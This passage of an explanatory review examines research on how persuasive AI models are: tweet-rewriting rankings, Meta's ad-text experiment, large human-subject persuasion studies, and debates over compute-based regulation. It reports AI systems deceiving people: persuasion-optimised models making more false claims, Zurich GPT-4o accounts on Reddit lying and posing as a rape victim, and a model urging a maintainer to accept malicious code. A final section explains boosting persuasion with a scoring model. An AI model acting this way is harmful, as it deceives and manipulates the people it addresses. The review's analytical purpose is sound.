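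Their own table contradicts this. The correlations are weak, from 0.04 for views to 0.21 for cost per purchase, but all are highly significant. The p-value for clicks, for example, has sixty zeros after the decimal point. With 1,000 ads, the correlation for clicks (0.076) would have a p-value of about 0.02. Getting the printed p-values would take about 47,000 data points, so each ad probably appears many times, perhaps once for each day it ran. If so, the data points aren't independent and the p-values are unreliable too.

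Budgets are also a strange way to measure a company's predictions, because it might spend more on a product that is hard to sell. A bigger budget normally buys more views, so a correlation of only 0.04 between budget and views suggests a problem with the data. The experiment in which Tan and colleagues asked people to pick the more retweeted version is much better evidence that this kind of prediction is hard.

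### Do the rewrites stay truthful?

Lying is an easy way to make an advertisement more persuasive, so Singh and colleagues ran two checks. First, they had GPT-4o compare the facts in rewritten tweets with those in the originals. The facts matched in 93.6% of the fine-tuned model's rewrites, compared with 84.2% of Vicuna's and 94.1% of GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning made the model more faithful to the original, but about one rewrite in sixteen still failed the check.

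Some additions are easy to miss. AARP, an American organisation for older people, tweeted a link to a report on technology trends. The fine-tuned model's version includes the phrase "the top 5 tech trends to watch for 2020", but the original tweet doesn't mention five trends.

The second check used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common false answers. Vicuna scored 35.1% on the stricter of two measures, and the four fine-tuned versions scored between 33.5% and 34.8%. The differences are within the margin of error, so training on persuasion did not noticeably make the model's answers less truthful. But a model can answer questions about health or history correctly and still exaggerate in an advertisement.

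### Tests with human readers

Pauli and colleagues had people compare original texts with models' rewrites, which the Adobe researchers did not do. They asked GPT-4, LLaMA-3 and Mixtral to make short texts from sources such as news, debates and appeals for donations more or less persuasive. Three people judged each of 2,697 pairs, choosing the text with more persuasive language and rating the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is fairly good for such a subjective question.

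When the model was told to make a text less persuasive, the judges mostly agreed that it had. They agreed less often when it was told to make a text more persuasive, and for arguments from ChangeMyView, their choices matched that instruction no better than chance.

This method avoids the problems with likes, promotion and timing, but it measures style. Pauli and colleagues say they don't test whether the persuasion succeeds. A reader can recognise a text as very persuasive and remain unmoved, or even be put off by it. They also trained a model on the human judgments to score new texts automatically, so their benchmark has an artificial judge too, though one trained on direct comparisons of rewrites.

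A live experiment at Meta comes closer to testing the Adobe method. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model called AdLlama to write variations of advertisers' text. They took pairs of texts that had run in the same past ad, with the same image, title and target audience, and trained a scoring model to recognise which text got more clicks per view. They then trained AdLlama to write texts that scored well. The scoring model has much the same role as the Oracle, but its training pairs are better matched than the tweets.

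They then tested AdLlama on the public for ten weeks in early 2024, randomly giving 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate good ads. About 3.3% of views led to a click with AdLlama, compared with 3.1% with the earlier model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for that increase of just under 1% to about 13%, so the true effect could be very small.

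Better wording may not be the only reason clicks rose. Advertisers choose which suggestions to use, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Facebook favours the variations that perform best, so creating more could raise clicks even if the average text were no better. Jiang and colleagues also measured clicks instead of purchases, because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. They compared two models but did not include a group of advertisers without AI help.

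Even so, this is the best evidence that the general approach can work. A model that learned from past responses got more responses from real people, who had no reason to respond as an AI judge would. The gain was far smaller than the gaps between paired tweets, where one version often has ten or more times as many likes as the other. This makes it more likely that something other than wording explains much of the difference within those pairs.

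## What do the findings add to the debate on AI persuasion?

Singh and colleagues think their results matter to lawmakers as well as marketers. They note that the EU AI Act and a Californian bill, SB 1047, single out models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. But a small model that the researchers trained for persuasion beat models they believe to be far larger. A law based only on training compute would therefore miss some of the most persuasive models.

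### The compute argument

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training adjusts the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, such as the LLaMA model underneath Vicuna, that gives:

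6 × (13 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 64 times as many as the model in this study needed. Fine-tuning that model on even a billion tokens of tweets would add only 0.05% to its total.

The argument also works only if the larger model is above the EU's threshold. LLaMA-3-70B, the larger model in the most trustworthy comparison, is below it, at about 6.3 × 10^24 training operations. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are probably above it, at roughly 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. Those are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses them in its own analysis. So the case against the EU's threshold depends on the 13B model's leads over GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and only the Oracle has scored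 those comparisons. California's threshold was 10^26, and on these estimates none of the models in the arena reached it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, shortly before Singh and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, and partly for the reason they give. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Newsom then convened a working group of AI experts, whose recommendations informed a successor bill, SB 53, according to Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

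SB 53 passed that September and, despite the veto message, still uses a compute threshold. As passed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks and large cyberattacks. Its list of catastrophes doesn't include persuasion, so lowering the compute threshold wouldn't make the law cover it.

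Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute is only meant as an early sign of general capability. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but not persuasiveness or most other skills. The EU act also lets the European Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on other criteria, such as its number of users or its benchmark results. A separate article bans AI systems of any size that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

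The weakest part of the argument is the inference from tweets to political danger. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A livelier tweet about a laptop sale may neither give reasons nor deceive.

Singh and colleagues are probably right that compute is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. But their tweet data can't settle the question, because it records only likes.

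### Size and training, tested on people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

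Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, or 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had all prepared for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had prepared with their own methods, the increase was only 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the estimated gain from a hundred times as much compute.

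They also tried two ways of training models to persuade. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the most successful earlier conversations, which is close to what Singh and colleagues did with tweets. It added 0.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The second used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3.

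With the reward model, the small Llama-3.1-8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, about a thirteenth of the EU threshold. This is much better evidence for the compute argument than the arena ratings, because real people judged the persuasiveness.

The reward model, however, was a version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model chose among the replies that the small model wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems with such methods. They may be right, but the system they tested needed GPT-4o to choose each reply, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who used it that way. Pairing a small model with an equally small reward model would test the claim better.

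The researchers' instructions to a model also mattered. A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

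Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but those claims were also less reliable. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

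The false claims seem to be more a side effect of producing so many claims than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Singh and colleagues' TruthfulQA check would not detect this side effect.

### AI against expert persuaders

The "best human persuader" in PersuasionArena is an old tweet, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against people who were trying to win. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were typing to a human or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

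The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control, points | AI's lead over them, points |
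|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching made their messages longer and led them to include more facts, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to be statistically significant.

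The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. It normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come from saying far more in the same time, rather than from arguing better sentence for sentence. Chatbots outside experiments don't normally have these limits, so they would keep that advantage.

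The last experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but the ratio between the total donations would be smaller if the control group also gave something.

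Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

A conversation like this has little in common with rewriting a tweet. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A tweet is much shorter than 200 words, so it has no room for dozens of facts, and it can't answer an objection. If models persuade people in conversation by supplying information quickly, a rating for rewording tweets is weak evidence of how persuasive they would be in conversation.

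### From the laboratory to the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that paid studies make persuasion unrealistically easy, because participants have already agreed to read what the persuader writes. It also argues that there is no sign of the laboratory effects in politics or on social media.

The best evidence for this comes from campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, texting a million people would produce about 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. These conversations lasted far longer than the 14 minutes typical in laboratory studies, so they may well have influenced the voters. But a campaign would have to text a great many people to change an election result this way.

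Tadepalli's argument from the election results is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Republicans might have done worse without the ads. And AI mostly makes ordinary ads cheaper to produce, so their failure would be weak evidence about how persuasive AI is in conversation.

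Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But that report is from 2024, when models were weaker, and it could include only operations that OpenAI had caught.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar but more tentative view. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of the median person and the median professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and doubts that donations of less than a pound provide much evidence about ordinary giving.

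But Linch also gives a reason to think experiments understate how persuasive models can be. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The accounts did better than about 98% of users, whereas OpenAI's test had put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. Ethical experiments can't measure how persuasive such lies are, but scammers would use them.

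Cost is another reason to expect only modest effects on elections. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is limited because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Other harms wouldn't show up in election results. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute of its own research, mentions reports of state-linked actors using AI to create false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to recruit. In one of the institute's own tests, a model tried to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The institute accepts that such cases don't show how effective this influence is. But the cases suggest that elections may be the wrong place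 to look for harm, since a fraudster needs to persuade only one person.

Attention isn't always hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These people start the conversation themselves. Any influence over them will probably go to the companies that decide what the chatbots argue for.

Where attention is scarce, the Adobe work may be more relevant than the conversation studies. Likes are a poor sign that anyone has changed their mind, but they show that people noticed a message. Similar training also raised clicks slightly in Meta's live test. Tadepalli's argument concerns politics and social media, so it doesn't rule out an effect on advertising.

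AI companies have treated the risk differently. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to rules for users and model behaviour. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks.

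### Dual use

Anyone who can score persuasion automatically can also increase it by generating many versions of a message and keeping the one with the highest score. The reward model in the 2025 study was used this way, and the Oracle could be used the same way for tweets. If the results for conversation carry over to tweets, the Oracle would be more useful to a propagandist than the fine-tuned model that writes them.

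Singh and colleagues planned to publish their data in stages. The team behind the 2026 study was more cautious and released its code and measurements but only 24 example conversations. Many of the others contain personal data, and conversations labelled with their effect on opinion could be used to train more persuasive models.

There is a good case for publishing at least some of this material, because outsiders can't check a claim about persuasion without seeing the data. Many of the problems with the matched tweets are visible only because the paper includes examples. Singh and colleagues also hope persuasive models could help with problems such as vaccine hesitancy.

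Releasing the tweet data probably adds only limited danger, because large organisations don't need it. Any company with years of posts or ad results can build its own pairs of weaker and stronger messages, as Meta did. A public release mainly helps people without such records, including academics and small charities but also scammers.

The Oracle may be easier to control than the data. Its owners could keep it on their own servers and limit how many versions of the same tweet a user can submit. This wouldn't hinder researchers, who need only one rewrite of each of many tweets to rate a model. It would slow down anyone testing many rewrites of one message to perfect it, although a determined user could get around the limit with several accounts.
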